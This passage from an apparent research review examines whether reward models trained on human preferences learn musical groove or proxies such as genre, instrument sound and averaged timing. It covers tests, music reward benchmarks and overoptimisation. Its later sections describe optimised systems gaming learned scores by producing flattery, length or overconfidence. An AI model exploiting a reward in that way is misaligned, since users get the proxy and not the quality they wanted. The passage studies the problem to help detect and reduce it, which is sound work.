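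**The labels carry enough signal.** Noise can increase reliance on a proxy without much effect on accuracy. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) randomly swapped winners and losers in a standard data set of AI answer comparisons. Swapping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 points. As the labels approached pure noise, the correlation between a model's scores and answer length rose from 0.16 to 0.39, although the two figures use different measures of correlation. Those labels contained no preference for long answers, so the tendency must have come from elsewhere, probably the pretrained network.

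Wu also found that swapping the 30% of pairs with the closest scores did much more damage than swapping the 30% with the widest gap. This is worrying for learning groove, since recordings that differ only in timing are likely to have close scores. Tien and colleagues found that noisy preferences made their robots perform much worse while test accuracy stayed high. One reward model with 99.5% accuracy on held-out comparisons led to worse behaviour than another with 98.5%.

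*PaTaRM* (2025) reports, by contrast, that flipping 10% to 20% of the labels improved one type of reward model. The paper suggests that mild noise disrupted superficial patterns the model would otherwise have exploited. This is possible, but the experiment did not test it directly. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that noise in common preference data sets ranges from minor to nearly 50%. Such estimates are hard to interpret, because a difference in taste can look like a wrong label.

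**One condition for learning the quality is that nothing easier to detect varies with it.** Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, made a proxy that matched the quality perfectly. A simulated robot had to pick up the larger of two cubes, and in the training comparisons the larger cube was always red. A standard reward model working from images chose correctly 83% of the time. When the researchers swapped the colours, it chose correctly only 17% of the time. The two figures add up to 100%, as they would if the model judged entirely by colour.

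When the model received numerical measurements instead of images, it was right 98% of the time in training conditions and 54% after the swap. Size was as informative as colour in both types of input, so the form of the input affected which one the model used. Tien and colleagues also found that their reaching robot did better as they removed more irrelevant features from the reward model's input.

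These conditions interact. If a model detects groove poorly because its input blurs timing, genre becomes relatively easier to detect. Noisy labels then make the errors from relying on genre harder to notice.

### Why more comparisons may not settle it

When Hwang and colleagues increased the number of comparisons per task from 200 to 2,000, the standard models improved only slightly on the swapped colours. None of the comparisons could distinguish size from colour.

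The raters can create a similar ambiguity. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) models a rater who does not fully attend to every comparison and sometimes falls back on a default choice. If $q$ is the probability of choosing item $i$ over item $j$, then

$$\log\frac{q}{1-q} = \beta_{ij}(v_i - v_j) + \eta_{ij}$$

where $v$ is the value the rater would assign after careful thought, $\beta$ is how much attention the rater pays and $\eta$ is the pull of the default.

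Suppose that 80% of listeners choose "Superstition" over "Hymn for Jaco", which makes the left side 1.39. They might have attended fully to a groove difference of 1.39, or they might have ignored groove and picked the song they knew, with a default of 1.39. The paper proves that any set of values can fit any set of choice probabilities if the defaults are free to vary. A larger reward model or more choices of the same kind can't resolve this ambiguity without some restriction on attention and defaults.

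This result concerns what researchers can infer from the choices alone. They can learn more by controlling what differs between the items, as in the groove experiments, where they edited timing.

### Tests that separate quality from proxy

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) gives a requirement for a good reward model: changing only a feature that doesn't affect the true reward should leave the score unchanged. For example, padding the solution to a maths problem should not raise its score. A model that gave every response the same score would meet this requirement, so the score should also change when only the quality changes.

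Minimal pairs test both requirements. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one of five features: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user or vagueness. Rewriting can introduce other changes, so they had the model rewrite each altered answer to remove the feature, then compared the two rewrites. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature.

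The models' choices conflicted with the human majority in about 39% of cases. Across the five features, having more of a feature correlated on average at −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's. The 39% overstates the models' errors somewhat, because the majority of three people is not always right. If each person were right 84% of the time, the majority would still be wrong in about 7% of pairs, and more often when the two versions were nearly equal.

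The study also shows why researchers need human judgments on the edited pairs. Reward models chose the version with list formatting 89.5% of the time, but people usually preferred the lists too, and the models disagreed with them in only about 15% of those pairs. Without the human judgments, the models' preference for lists would look like a strong bias.

If editing is too difficult, researchers can look for matched pairs, such as two soul songs with different amounts of groove. These pairs control only for the proxies that somebody thought of, and the two songs may still differ in tempo, familiarity or recording quality. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reviews evidence that reward models usually rely on several correlated proxies, so a model that passes a test for one may still be using another.

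Researchers can also remove part of the input and see whether the scores change. Xu, Dong and colleagues did this with reward models that grade solutions to maths problems in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025). Deleting the problem changed the scores less than deleting half of the solution. When one reward model picked the best of 16 solutions, its picks were correct 66.5% of the time on average with the problem and 66.1% without it.

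Replacing the problem with a different one changed these models' scores more than deleting it did. The models apparently checked whether the solution fitted the problem when they had one, but could also score solutions without it, perhaps because solutions repeat much of the problem. Removal tests can therefore miss a feature if the remaining input contains the same information. These models had learned from labels of correct and incorrect solutions, though, not from preferences.

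A researcher could test a music reward model by playing every part of each song with the same piano sound, which would remove many clues to genre but keep the rhythm. If the model's ranking of the songs then changed a lot but listeners' rankings did not, the model had probably been relying on the sound of the instruments.

New sources of data help when the proxy is related to the quality differently in them. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) shows that learning from several sources can separate real features from proxies if the sources differ enough to expose every proxy. In the cube experiment, the larger cube was red in two tasks and blue in two others. A model trained on images from one task of each kind scored only 17% at picking up the larger cube after the colour swap, while one trained on all four tasks scored 53%. A groove model would learn more from groovy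 folk songs and stiff soul songs than from another collection in which soul grooves more than folk.

Developers can seek out informative comparisons. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models at once and asked people about the clips on which the models' predictions differed most. In some tasks, this worked worse than choosing clips at random. A developer worried about genre could instead train a model on genre alone and ask listeners about pairs where its predictions differ from the main model's.

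### Changing the training data

Several of these tests can also be used for training. Moya and colleagues add ties, pairs of equally good answers that differ in a proxy. Each answer wins half the time, so the model learns not to prefer either. A tie has no effect if the model already scores the two answers equally, so they propose choosing the ties where the scores differ most. A tie for groove might be the same performance with two different guitar sounds, provided a check shows that listeners find both versions equally groovy.

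Liu and colleagues instead give less weight to training pairs that seem to encourage a proxy. During training, they strip formatting and padding from the winning answer and check how much its lead over the loser changes. If it changes a lot, the pair counts for less. This raised accuracy on the hard pairs from 41.3% to 50.0% with almost no loss on the easy ones. Calculating the changes only once, before training, gave worse results than not reweighting at all, because the model had not yet begun to rely on any proxy.

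Bharadwaj and colleagues added pairs in which the answer with the exaggerated feature loses, which reduced conflicts with the human majority from 39.4% to 32.5%.

All of these methods help, but much of the problem remains. They also require someone to decide which features are irrelevant, and that decision can be wrong. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes an earlier study in which two methods for reducing length bias lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts for which people preferred longer answers. The risk is greater for a quality that raters can't explain, because a developer might remove the feature the raters were responding to.

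### A test for groove

The downbeat experiment suggests a good test, because the edit is small and had a large effect on experienced jazz musicians. A researcher would make two versions of each piano recording: one with the soloist's downbeats on time and one with them 30 milliseconds late. Unlike in the original experiment, both versions should have exactly the same rhythm section. Both should also go through the same editing software, so that traces of editing don't distinguish them. Bharadwaj and colleagues rewrote both versions of their answers for the same reason. Jazz musicians would choose the version with more groove, and the reward model would score each version separately.

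The number of comparisons needed depends on how often listeners prefer the delayed version. In the original experiment, 41% of groove ratings for the delayed version were high (3 or 4 out of 4), compared with 17% for the quantised version. If a listener's two ratings were independent, and listeners chose at random when both were high or both low, they would pick the delayed version about 62% of the time.

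To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true rate $p$ from guessing, at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs about

$$n = \left(\frac{0.98 + 0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p - 0.5}\right)^2$$

independent choices. For 62%, that is about 135. (The same method shows how much matching helps in the genre example. With the better listeners, 15 pairs from a single genre would be enough to tell the groove model from guessing, but telling 84% from 77% on ordinary pairs would take about 280.)

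Testing the reward model requires many recordings, because the model gives each version the same score every time. A thousand listeners judging three recordings would establish which versions people prefer but would provide only three tests of the model. Each recording also needs enough listeners to identify the preferred version reasonably well.

With 15 listeners per recording, a majority would pick the truly preferred version about 83% of the time. If the reward model picked it in 70% of recordings, it would match the majority in about 63%. Detecting that would take about 110 recordings, or 1,650 choices. If each choice involved two 20-second clips and a few seconds to decide, the musicians would spend about 20 hours in total. With only one listener per recording, the researcher would need about 850 recordings. These figures assume the effect is equally strong in every recording, which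 is unlikely given how "Serenade to a Cuckoo" turned out, so a pilot study should come first.

Two additional versions would help explain the result. In one, every note the soloist plays is 30 milliseconds late, a change that had no significant effect on the musicians' ratings. A reward model that raised its score as much for this version would be responding to lateness in general. In the other, all the pianist's natural timing deviations are twice as large, which should lower the score.

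A model that passed would have learned one part of groove in one style of music. If it failed, the researcher could train a simple classifier to tell the two versions apart from the reward model's input. If the classifier also fails, the input has probably lost the timing, in which case more preference data wouldn't help. If the classifier succeeds, the input contains the timing information but the reward model hasn't learned to use it, so comparisons between edited recordings would be worth adding to the training data.

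## Do models trained on musical judgments learn groove or a proxy for it?

Researchers have trained some models to predict groove ratings and others to predict which of two pieces of music people will prefer. These models learned from finished recordings and AI-generated clips, which differ from one another in many ways at once, so the evidence about what they learned is mostly indirect. It comes from checking which musical features raise or lower the models' scores.

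### Predicting groove ratings from sound

Marmoret, Farrugia and Stupacher (2026), in *Can Pre-Trained Deep Learning Models Predict Groove Ratings?*, used 148 songs ranging from funk and soul to heavy metal. For an earlier study by Senn and colleagues, listeners had rated how much they would like to dance to each song, how much they liked listening to it and how well it would suit a party. The groove rating summarises the three answers in one number, so it reflects how much people enjoy a song as well as how much they want to move to it.

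The researchers ran each song through seven pretrained audio networks, none of which had learned from groove ratings, and recorded the embeddings. They then fitted a weighted sum of each network's numbers to the ratings of three quarters of the songs and used it to predict the ratings of the rest. They rotated the songs until each one had a prediction, and repeated the procedure with five random divisions. Their measure of success was

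$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (\text{rating} - \text{prediction})^2}{\sum (\text{rating} - \text{average rating})^2}$$

A perfect set of predictions scores 1, and predicting the average rating for every song scores 0.

The best network, MuQ, scored 0.54, which implies a correlation of at least 0.73 between predicted and actual ratings. The next best scored 0.35, and two scored about 0.05. Sixteen standard sound measurements, including event density and pulse clarity, together scored only 0.03. This is surprising because Madison's five rhythmic measures accounted for about half of the variation in groove. But predicting songs left out of the fitting is harder than describing songs included in it, and the two studies used very different music.

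The other networks' embeddings may contain information about groove despite their low scores. The embeddings had between 512 and 9,984 numbers per song, but the researchers fit the weights on only 111 songs at a time. They also chose a single penalty on large weights by eye and used it for every network. MERT, which had the longest embedding, scored 0.04, but it might have scored differently with more songs or a better-tuned penalty.

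MuQ predicted answers about dancing (0.59) much better than those about listening (0.35). Marmoret and colleagues suggest people agree more about what is danceable than about what they like to listen to. This fits Madison's finding that listeners agreed more about groove than about which music was good.

### Is the best model using genre?

The researchers then used software to split each song into vocals, bass, drums and everything else, such as guitars, keyboards and horns. They repeated the predictions with MuQ's embedding of each part.

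| Input | Groove (R²) | Dancing (R²) | Listening (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocals | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Drums | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| Bass | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| Other instruments | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| Whole song | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.35 |

The drums and bass did not give the best predictions, as they should have if the predictions depended mainly on rhythm. Funk, pop and rock songs formed almost separate clusters in a plot of the embeddings of the other instruments, but overlapped more in the plots for drums, bass and vocals. Funk songs often included horn sections, while the other instruments in the rock songs were often just distorted guitars. Funk also had the highest average groove ratings. Marmoret and colleagues conclude that the model probably uses genre as its main proxy for groove.

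This is plausible, partly because they used a version of MuQ whose training included matching music to text descriptions. Such descriptions often name the genre or the instruments, so the embedding probably makes both easy to detect.

But the comparison between parts is weaker evidence than it looks. With 148 songs, a rough 95% confidence interval is 0.30 to 0.54 for the other instruments and 0.17 to 0.42 for the bass. The difference is less uncertain than these intervals suggest, because all the parts came from the same songs, but the researchers didn't test it. The small error margins in their paper show how much the results varied between random divisions of the same songs, not how much they would vary with new songs.

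Guitars, keyboards and horns also play rhythms. A funk guitarist's short chords between the beats can add a lot to the groove, so the model may still be using rhythm when it predicts groove well from these instruments. The separation software may also leave traces of the drums in the other parts. MuQ was probably trained on few isolated drum tracks, so it may represent them poorly.

The clusters show that the embedding contains information about genre, but not that the fitted formula used it. It would help to know how well genre labels alone predict the ratings and how well MuQ ranks songs within a genre, but the researchers report neither. If genre labels alone scored nearly 0.54 and MuQ ranked funk songs poorly, the researchers' explanation would be hard to dispute.

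Genre could also be more than a proxy for groove, since groove ratings depend heavily on which genres listeners like. A model may need to consider genre to predict ratings accurately, even though a model of groove itself should not score a stiff funk song higher for being funk.

### How averaging can remove timing

A reward model can also miss timing because its input no longer contains that information. An audio network typically produces a list of numbers for each short slice of a recording, and developers often average these lists over time to get one embedding for the whole clip. Suppose one of the numbers is high whenever a snare drum sounds. Its average shows how much snare the clip contains, but that average is the same whether the strokes fall on the beat or 30 milliseconds late.

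The Fourier transform, which splits a sequence into patterns that repeat a whole number of times, makes this precise. If $z(t)$ is the number for slice $t$ in a clip of $T$ slices, the component that repeats $k$ times per clip is

$$Z(k) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} z(t)\, e^{-2\pi i k t/T}$$

Delaying the sound by $d$ slices multiplies this component by $e^{-2\pi i k d/T}$ (ignoring any notes the delay pushes past the end of the clip). This changes the component's angle, which records the timing, but not its size. When $k = 0$, the multiplier is 1, so the delay changes nothing. $Z(0)$ is the sum of all the numbers, or $T$ times their average, so averaging keeps only the one component that a delay cannot change.

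Marincione, Mancusi and colleagues (2026), in *PHALAR*, built a model that keeps the first eight components, including their angles. They tested it by giving it some of the instruments from a track, such as the drums and bass, and asking it to find the missing instruments from the same passage among several options. For comparison, they tried two general-purpose networks: CLAP, which learned to match sounds to text descriptions, and MERT, which learned to fill in hidden stretches of music. These are the results on one collection of multitrack recordings:

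| Method | Correct, 8 options | Correct, 64 options |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 12.5% | 1.6% |
| CLAP, comparing embeddings directly | 12.9% | 1.2% |
| MERT averaged over time, comparing directly | 14.1% | 1.8% |
| MERT averaged over time, with a trained head | 63.5% | 27.8% |
| MERT with a trained head that preserves timing | 67.4% | 45.9% |
| PHALAR | 86.8% | 70.9% |

A head is a small network that developers train on top of a larger one. In both MERT versions with a trained head, the researchers kept MERT itself frozen, or unchanged. The 67.4% therefore shows that MERT's output already contained much of the information the task requires.

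The researchers blame averaging for CLAP's failure, but their MERT results suggest that this is only part of the reason. Directly comparing embeddings measures how similar two sounds are, and a bass line doesn't have to sound like the drums it fits. Training a head on the averaged MERT features raised accuracy from near chance to 63.5%. Preserving the timing added only 4 points with eight options, though it added 18 with 64. So averaging discarded useful information, but much less than CLAP's score suggests.

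Averaging can preserve some timing information because MERT computes each slice's numbers from the surrounding music as well as the slice itself. For example, one of those numbers could be high whenever the bass enters just after the drums, so its average would be higher for a clip with a late bass.

Matching parts is a much coarser task than hearing microtiming. Parts from different tracks usually differ in key, chords or tempo, so a model can reject most wrong options without measuring small delays. PHALAR's summary of each clip is also coarse. The fastest pattern it keeps repeats seven times per clip, or about once every 1.4 seconds in a 10-second clip, so a 30-millisecond delay is only about 2% of a cycle. The model might still detect such a small shift, but the researchers directly tested its sensitivity to timing with delays of up to 1.7 seconds.

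PHALAR was also trained on which parts belonged together, without any human judgments. When 22 listeners rated how well real and generated bass and drum parts fitted a track, its scores correlated with their ratings at 0.39. When Marincione and colleagues left out the real parts, the correlation fell to 0.28 and PHALAR was no longer significantly better than the alternatives. They warn that using the model to filter music could enforce rigid timing and penalise human grooves. The model has a component that could in principle allow for musicians who consistently play late, but they did not test this.

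### Reward models for music

In 2024, Cideron and colleagues at Google published MusicRL, an early large project to train on musical preferences. They collected about 300,000 choices that users of a music generator made between pairs of clips, fitted a reward model to those choices, and trained the generator on the reward model's scores. MusicRL was never released, according to *CMI-RewardBench* (Ma, Xia and colleagues, 2026), whose own data and models are public.

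Ma and colleagues had 31 annotators compare 4,027 pairs of AI-generated clips. For each pair, the annotators chose the clip that better followed the instructions and, separately, the more musical one. The researchers trained a reward model first on about 110,000 pairs labelled by Qwen3-Omni, a language model that accepts audio, and then on human judgments. The reward model pools frozen MuQ embeddings over time before computing a score.

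This model matched the human choice of the more musical clip in 78.2% of 500 test pairs. Other annotators who judged the same pairs agreed with the original choices 75.2% of the time. The model matched those choices about as well as another annotator did, since a gap of 3 points could easily be chance with 500 pairs. If all the pairs were equally hard, a model could match at most about 85% of the original choices.

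It is unclear how much these judgments reflected groove. Annotators judging musicality considered melody, structure, "rhythmic stability" and production quality together. Their glossary listed "Groovy, Steady, Driving" as positive descriptions of rhythm and "Off-beat, Unstable, Chaotic" as negative ones. This treats groove as a form of steadiness, although moderate syncopation often increases groove. The glossary was mainly for writing comments, so it may have had little effect on the annotators' choices. But if it did affect them, a model trained on those choices could learn to prefer rigid rhythms, even though the annotators thought they were rewarding groove.

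A version of the model that received the instructions for each clip was right about musicality 75.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for a version that received only the sound. The annotators were supposed to judge musicality independently of the instructions. Ma and colleagues suggest that the instructions may have shaped what the annotators expected to hear, or that the model may have found a shortcut. The scores also tended to be higher for classical, jazz and pop than for electronic or experimental music, although this tendency had less effect on the choices between pairs.

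### TuneJury

In *TuneJury*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a smaller reward model on 17,554 pairs from four public data sets. The model takes CLAP embeddings of the sound and any text prompt, plus MERT features averaged over time. A small network, fitted with the Bradley–Terry model, turns these into a score. On 2,035 new pairs, TuneJury matched 70.9% of human choices.

| Data set | Judges | Test pairs | Accuracy |
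|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | Crowdworkers | 1,560 | 67.4% |
| MusicPrefs | Crowdworkers | 206 | 71.8% |
| Music Arena | Visitors to a website | 20 | 80.0% |
| SongEval | Professional musicians | 249 | 90.8% |

The musicians had rated the SongEval songs one at a time, and the researchers created pairs only from songs whose average ratings differed by at least half a point. This excluded the close calls, so the accuracy on SongEval doesn't show that professionals are easier to predict. The Music Arena figure comes from only 20 pairs, and on a separate set of 1,340 pairs, accuracy was 71.9%.

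TuneJury's accuracy depended heavily on how far apart it scored the two pieces of music in a pair. It was right 46% of the time, no better than guessing, in the tenth of pairs with the closest scores, and 97% of the time in the tenth with the widest gap. Two versions of one performance that differ only in timing would probably get close scores.

To estimate how well people predict the votes, two of the researchers judged 30 of the Music Arena pairs. They matched the original votes 63% and 70% of the time, but matched each other 87% of the time. TuneJury therefore seems to predict the votes about as well as a person does, though 30 pairs are too few to be sure. The researchers may have agreed more with each other than with the votes because they share tastes, or because they listen more carefully than visitors to a website do. A reward model trained on the votes learns the visitors' standards.

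### What raises TuneJury's score

TuneJury's score doesn't measure groove, and the researchers don't claim it does. When they scored large public music collections, the results differed in several ways from the findings of groove studies. In one collection, folk was among the highest-scoring tags, whereas Janata's students rated folk songs lower in groove than soul. In another, of synthesised files, the score was almost unrelated to tempo, although faster songs were rated higher in groove in Janata's study. In a third, clips labelled as drums, voice or synthesiser scored about 0.8 points lower than clips labelled as guitar, piano or violin. For a gap of that size, TuneJury predicts that about 69% of people would prefer the higher-scoring clip.

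These patterns come from comparing different pieces of music, so the instruments might not be the cause. For better evidence, Kim and colleagues ran a small experiment in which they re-rendered 300 of the synthesised files with a different set of instrument samples, keeping the notes and timing the same. The rankings of the two versions correlated at only 0.69, and only a third of the original top tenth stayed in the top tenth. The sound of the instruments clearly has a large effect on the score. The experiment doesn't show whether it should, because people may also prefer some samples to others, and nobody asked listeners to compare the two versions.

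The score is sensitive to some aspects of time despite the averaging. When the researchers played eight clips backwards, the average score fell from −0.10 to −0.74. They take this to mean that TuneJury captures musically meaningful structure in time. But playing music backwards also changes the sound of each note. A reversed piano note swells and then stops, instead of starting suddenly and fading. The model could detect this without following the rhythm.

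TuneJury may also rely on the characteristic sound of particular music generators. Its accuracy fell to about 54% on votes from February and March 2026, when newer generators had joined Music Arena, and was about 64% in April. Some of the drop may be because newer clips are closer in quality, but TuneJury also consistently overrated or underrated certain generators. The researchers corrected for this by subtracting an offset $\beta$ for each generator:

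$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-\left[(r(A) - \beta_A) - (r(B) - \beta_B)\right]\right)}$$

Here $r$ is TuneJury's original score, and $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the offsets for the generators that made the two clips. With about 100 new votes, the offsets raised accuracy on the February and March clips by about 5 points, but the same offsets lowered accuracy on the April clips, so the correction did not last.

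### Using the scores to select and improve music

Both groups also used their reward models to get better music out of existing generators. Ma and colleagues generated several clips for each prompt, kept the one with the highest score, and asked people to compare the results for 50 prompts. With one generator, listeners preferred the best of ten clips to the best of three (p = 0.016). With another, they had no significant preference among the best of ten, the best of three and an unselected clip. They preferred real music to the generated clips.

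Kim and colleagues tried three methods but collected no new human judgments, so they showed only that the scores went up. The first method was also to pick the highest-scoring of several clips. The average score rose as the number of clips grew to 32, as would be expected when selecting by score.

The second method adjusted the random noise a generator starts from. For one generator with poor initial scores, this raised the average score from −0.98 to 0.58 and made its clips more similar to a reference collection of real music. It also raised another generator's score from 0.16 to 0.40, but made that generator's clips less similar to the collection.

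The third method retrained a generator on the highest-scoring tenth of its own clips. One round raised the average score from −0.26 to between −0.10 and 0.15, depending on how strongly the researchers adjusted the generator. The clips again became less similar to the reference collection. After three rounds with the weakest adjustment, the average score was −0.43, lower than before retraining.

Kim and colleagues argue that this drift is evidence of a real but imperfect preference signal, because random noise would not produce such a consistent pattern. But the pattern rules out little besides noise, since a model that simply rewarded guitars would also give higher scores after training and push the generator's clips away from a varied collection of music.

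### Testing the models on timing

Language models that accept audio are a possible alternative, and they can also explain their judgments. According to Marmoret and colleagues, however, *LLMs Can Read Music, but Struggle to Hear It* (Carone, Roman and Ripollés, 2026) found that such models could not understand syncopated beats from audio. Ma and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro matched 70.0% of human choices about musicality and Gemini 3 Pro matched 65.8%, both lower than the score of their own specialised model. Newer models may do better.

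None of the four groups whose audio models appear in this section reports testing its model on pairs of recordings that differ only in timing. We therefore don't know whether MuQ would predict less groove if an editor doubled the timing deviations in a funk recording, or whether TuneJury would score a jazz solo higher if its downbeats came late. Marmoret and colleagues plan to look for the features behind their predictions, including microtiming.

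TuneJury would be easy to test because the model is public. Its raters chose the music they preferred overall, not the music with more groove, so the result would need careful interpretation. If TuneJury's scores didn't change when downbeats were late, averaging its input might have removed the delay, or its raters might never have cared about it. Asking the same listeners both which version they prefer and which one grooves more would help separate these explanations.

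## What happens when a system is optimised against the learned score?

Developers can use a learned score to pick the best of many outputs or to train the system, and both uses favour whatever raises the score. If a proxy raises it, the system will produce more of the proxy, including in combinations that no rater has judged.

### What raises the score besides quality

Length is the best-known proxy in reward models for text, but there are others. *One Bias After Another* (2026) finds that even state-of-the-art reward models give higher scores to flattering and overconfident answers and respond to the writing style of particular language models. *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that when developers correct a score for length, optimisation can shift towards other proxies, most likely flattery and a confident tone.

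The size of the problem depends on which model judges the answers. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that people chose the more flattering of two answers about half the time, and reward models chose it at a similar rate. Language models prompted to act as judges chose it about 75% to 85% of the time.

Reward models can also do well on ordinary tests by detecting mistakes. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) tried to prevent this with WritingPreferenceBench, a benchmark of 1,800 pairs of texts in English and Chinese, from poems to advertisements. The researchers filtered out texts with serious grammatical or factual errors and pairs with large differences in length. Trained annotators scored each text from 0 to 3 for creative quality, and the benchmark includes only pairs where at least two of three annotators agreed on the better text.

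The researchers tested 21 models. Four standard reward models, which turn a text directly into a score, picked the better text 52.7% of the time on average. Fourteen general language models, including OpenAI's o3, averaged 53.9%. Three generative reward models, which write out their reasoning before choosing, averaged about 65%. (The 81.8% in the paper's summary is one model's score on the English texts.)

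The paper concludes that standard reward models mainly detect errors, and that judging style may require written reasoning. The first conclusion is plausible, but it rests on only four models. One of them came from a project on grading maths solutions, and another judged 62.6% of the English pairs correctly, which is far above chance for 1,200 pairs. The case for written reasoning is weaker, because another generative model the same size as the best one scored only 56.8% in English, and general language models that reasoned first did no better than those that didn't.

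*RMGAP* (2026), a newer benchmark of how well reward models handle diverse preferences, points the other way. One standard reward model was right in 67.7% of writing comparisons, slightly more than in reasoning comparisons. A generative model fell from 65.7% on reasoning to 62.4% on writing. The two benchmarks differ too much to compare their scores directly, but *RMGAP* makes it hard to argue that standard reward models can't judge style.

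Polish is harder to separate from quality, because people often like it too. In *How LLMs See Creativity*, Orwig and Beaty (2026) asked six models that accept images, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, to rate the creativity of 992 AI-generated images and 1,500 hand-drawn sketches on a scale of 1 to 5. For the sketches, they instructed the models to focus on the originality of the idea rather than artistic quality.

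Every model rated the polished, AI-generated images higher than people did and the sketches lower. People gave the AI-generated images 2.39 on average, while the models' averages ranged from 2.67 to 3.63. For the sketches, people averaged 2.95 and the models between 1.79 and 2.19. When three of the models wrote out their reasoning, they tended to give more generous ratings the more they wrote about visual quality. Reasoning did not bring their ratings closer to people's.

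Polish may not be the whole explanation, because the two sets differ in other ways too and different people rated them. These were also general models following a prompt, not reward models fitted to human choices. Within the AI-generated images, their ratings correlated with people's at between 0.57 and 0.68, so a developer could use one of these models to choose among such images with some success. When choosing between AI-generated images and sketches, the same model would pick too many of the AI-generated ones.

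### Why optimisation widens the gap

Suppose a music generator produces clips whose scores and groove both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) and correlate at 0.6, about as well as the image models did with people. The developer generates 16 clips and keeps the one with the highest score. On average, the highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution is 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. The expected groove of that clip is

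$$0.6 \times 1.77 \approx 1.06$$

standard deviations above the mean. The other 0.71 comes from features that raise the score but not the groove. Choosing the highest score selects for those features as well.

With 1,000 clips instead of 16, the difference between score and groove grows from 0.71 to 1.30. But groove also rises, so the developer still benefits from generating more clips.

The result is worse if the most extreme scores come from something other than groove. Suppose one clip in 1,000 is a burst of noise that the reward model scores at +5, although its groove is −2. These clips would lower the overall correlation only from 0.60 to 0.58, and a test set of 500 pairs would contain about one of them. The last column of the table shows how they affect the chosen clip.

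| Clips generated | Score of the chosen clip, no noise | Its groove, no noise | Its groove, with rare noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.06 | 1.01 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.50 | 1.17 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.94 | −0.55 |

The chance that at least one clip is noise is less than 2% with 16 clips and 63% with 1,000. When a noise clip is present, it almost always gets the highest score. Average groove peaks at about 1.2 with roughly 65 clips and then falls, while the average score keeps rising.

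The overall correlation is therefore a poor guide to how far a developer can safely optimise. That depends on whether very high scores usually come from quality or from error, which in turn depends on the tails of the two distributions, meaning how common extreme values are. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), optimisation stays useful when quality has the heavier tail, but as the tail of the error becomes heavier, optimisation stops improving quality and can eventually reduce it. Similarly, *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) argues that, for problems with checkable answers, picking the best of many answers can keep helping even when the scores have a heavy tail, as long as correct answers dominate that tail.

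The method of optimisation matters too. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that, for a broad class of heavy-tailed scores, picking the best of several outputs avoids the severe failures that can occur with reinforcement learning. Picking selects from a limited number of outputs by the original system, whereas reinforcement learning can make the system produce outputs that it would almost never have produced before.

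A score can also cause harm by leaving something out, even if it measures everything else correctly. In 2020, Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell analysed the case where people care about several attributes that compete for limited resources, but the score includes only some of them. They proved that, under fairly general conditions, optimising the score drives the omitted attributes as low as possible and can leave people much worse off than before.

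Suppose a system has 10 units of effort to divide between steadiness $s$ and variety $v$. Listeners value the result at $\sqrt{s} + \sqrt{v}$, but the score counts only steadiness. If the system starts with 2 units on steadiness and 8 on variety, the value is 4.24. As effort moves to steadiness, the value rises to 4.47 at an even split, then falls to 3.16 when nothing is left for variety. If a developer checked with listeners only early on, the score would seem to work.

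### Overoptimisation in experiments

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured such a rise and fall in 2022. They used a large reward model as a stand-in for people, trained smaller reward models on its choices, and optimised a language model against the smaller ones. They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence $K$, which says how far the system's outputs have moved from those of the original system. For picking the best of $n$ outputs, the usual formula is

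$$K = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

or about 1.8 for the best of 16. As $K$ grew, the large model's score at first rose roughly in line with $\sqrt{K}$. It then fell, although the smaller models' scores kept rising.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes later work showing that this rise and fall is inevitable for a broad class of methods that select among outputs. It can't be inevitable for every score, since quality never falls in the example above when the noise is removed.

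More preference data allows more optimisation, but the returns diminish quickly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied a simplified model in which the quality of outputs is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. They proved that the average gain in quality can be at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K, \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $p$ is the share of all possible outputs that are relevant to a given prompt. At first, the amount of optimisation limits the gain. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, the data does, and further optimisation can't raise the limit.

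They then trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and used each one to pick the highest-scoring of up to 8,192 answers. Each model's highest gain closely followed the square root of $\log M$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to that, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would increase it by only about 40%. As in Gao's experiments, a large reward model chose the preferred answer in each comparison, so the results may differ with human raters.

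In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) studied creative writing, where quality is about as hard to define as groove. They trained a large reference judge on pairs of Reddit stories, treating the story with more votes as the better one. The judge picked that story in 79% of new pairs. They then trained smaller judges to imitate it, and trained writing models on the smaller judges' choices. Throughout training, they had the reference judge compare the writing models' stories, and converted its choices into Elo ratings.

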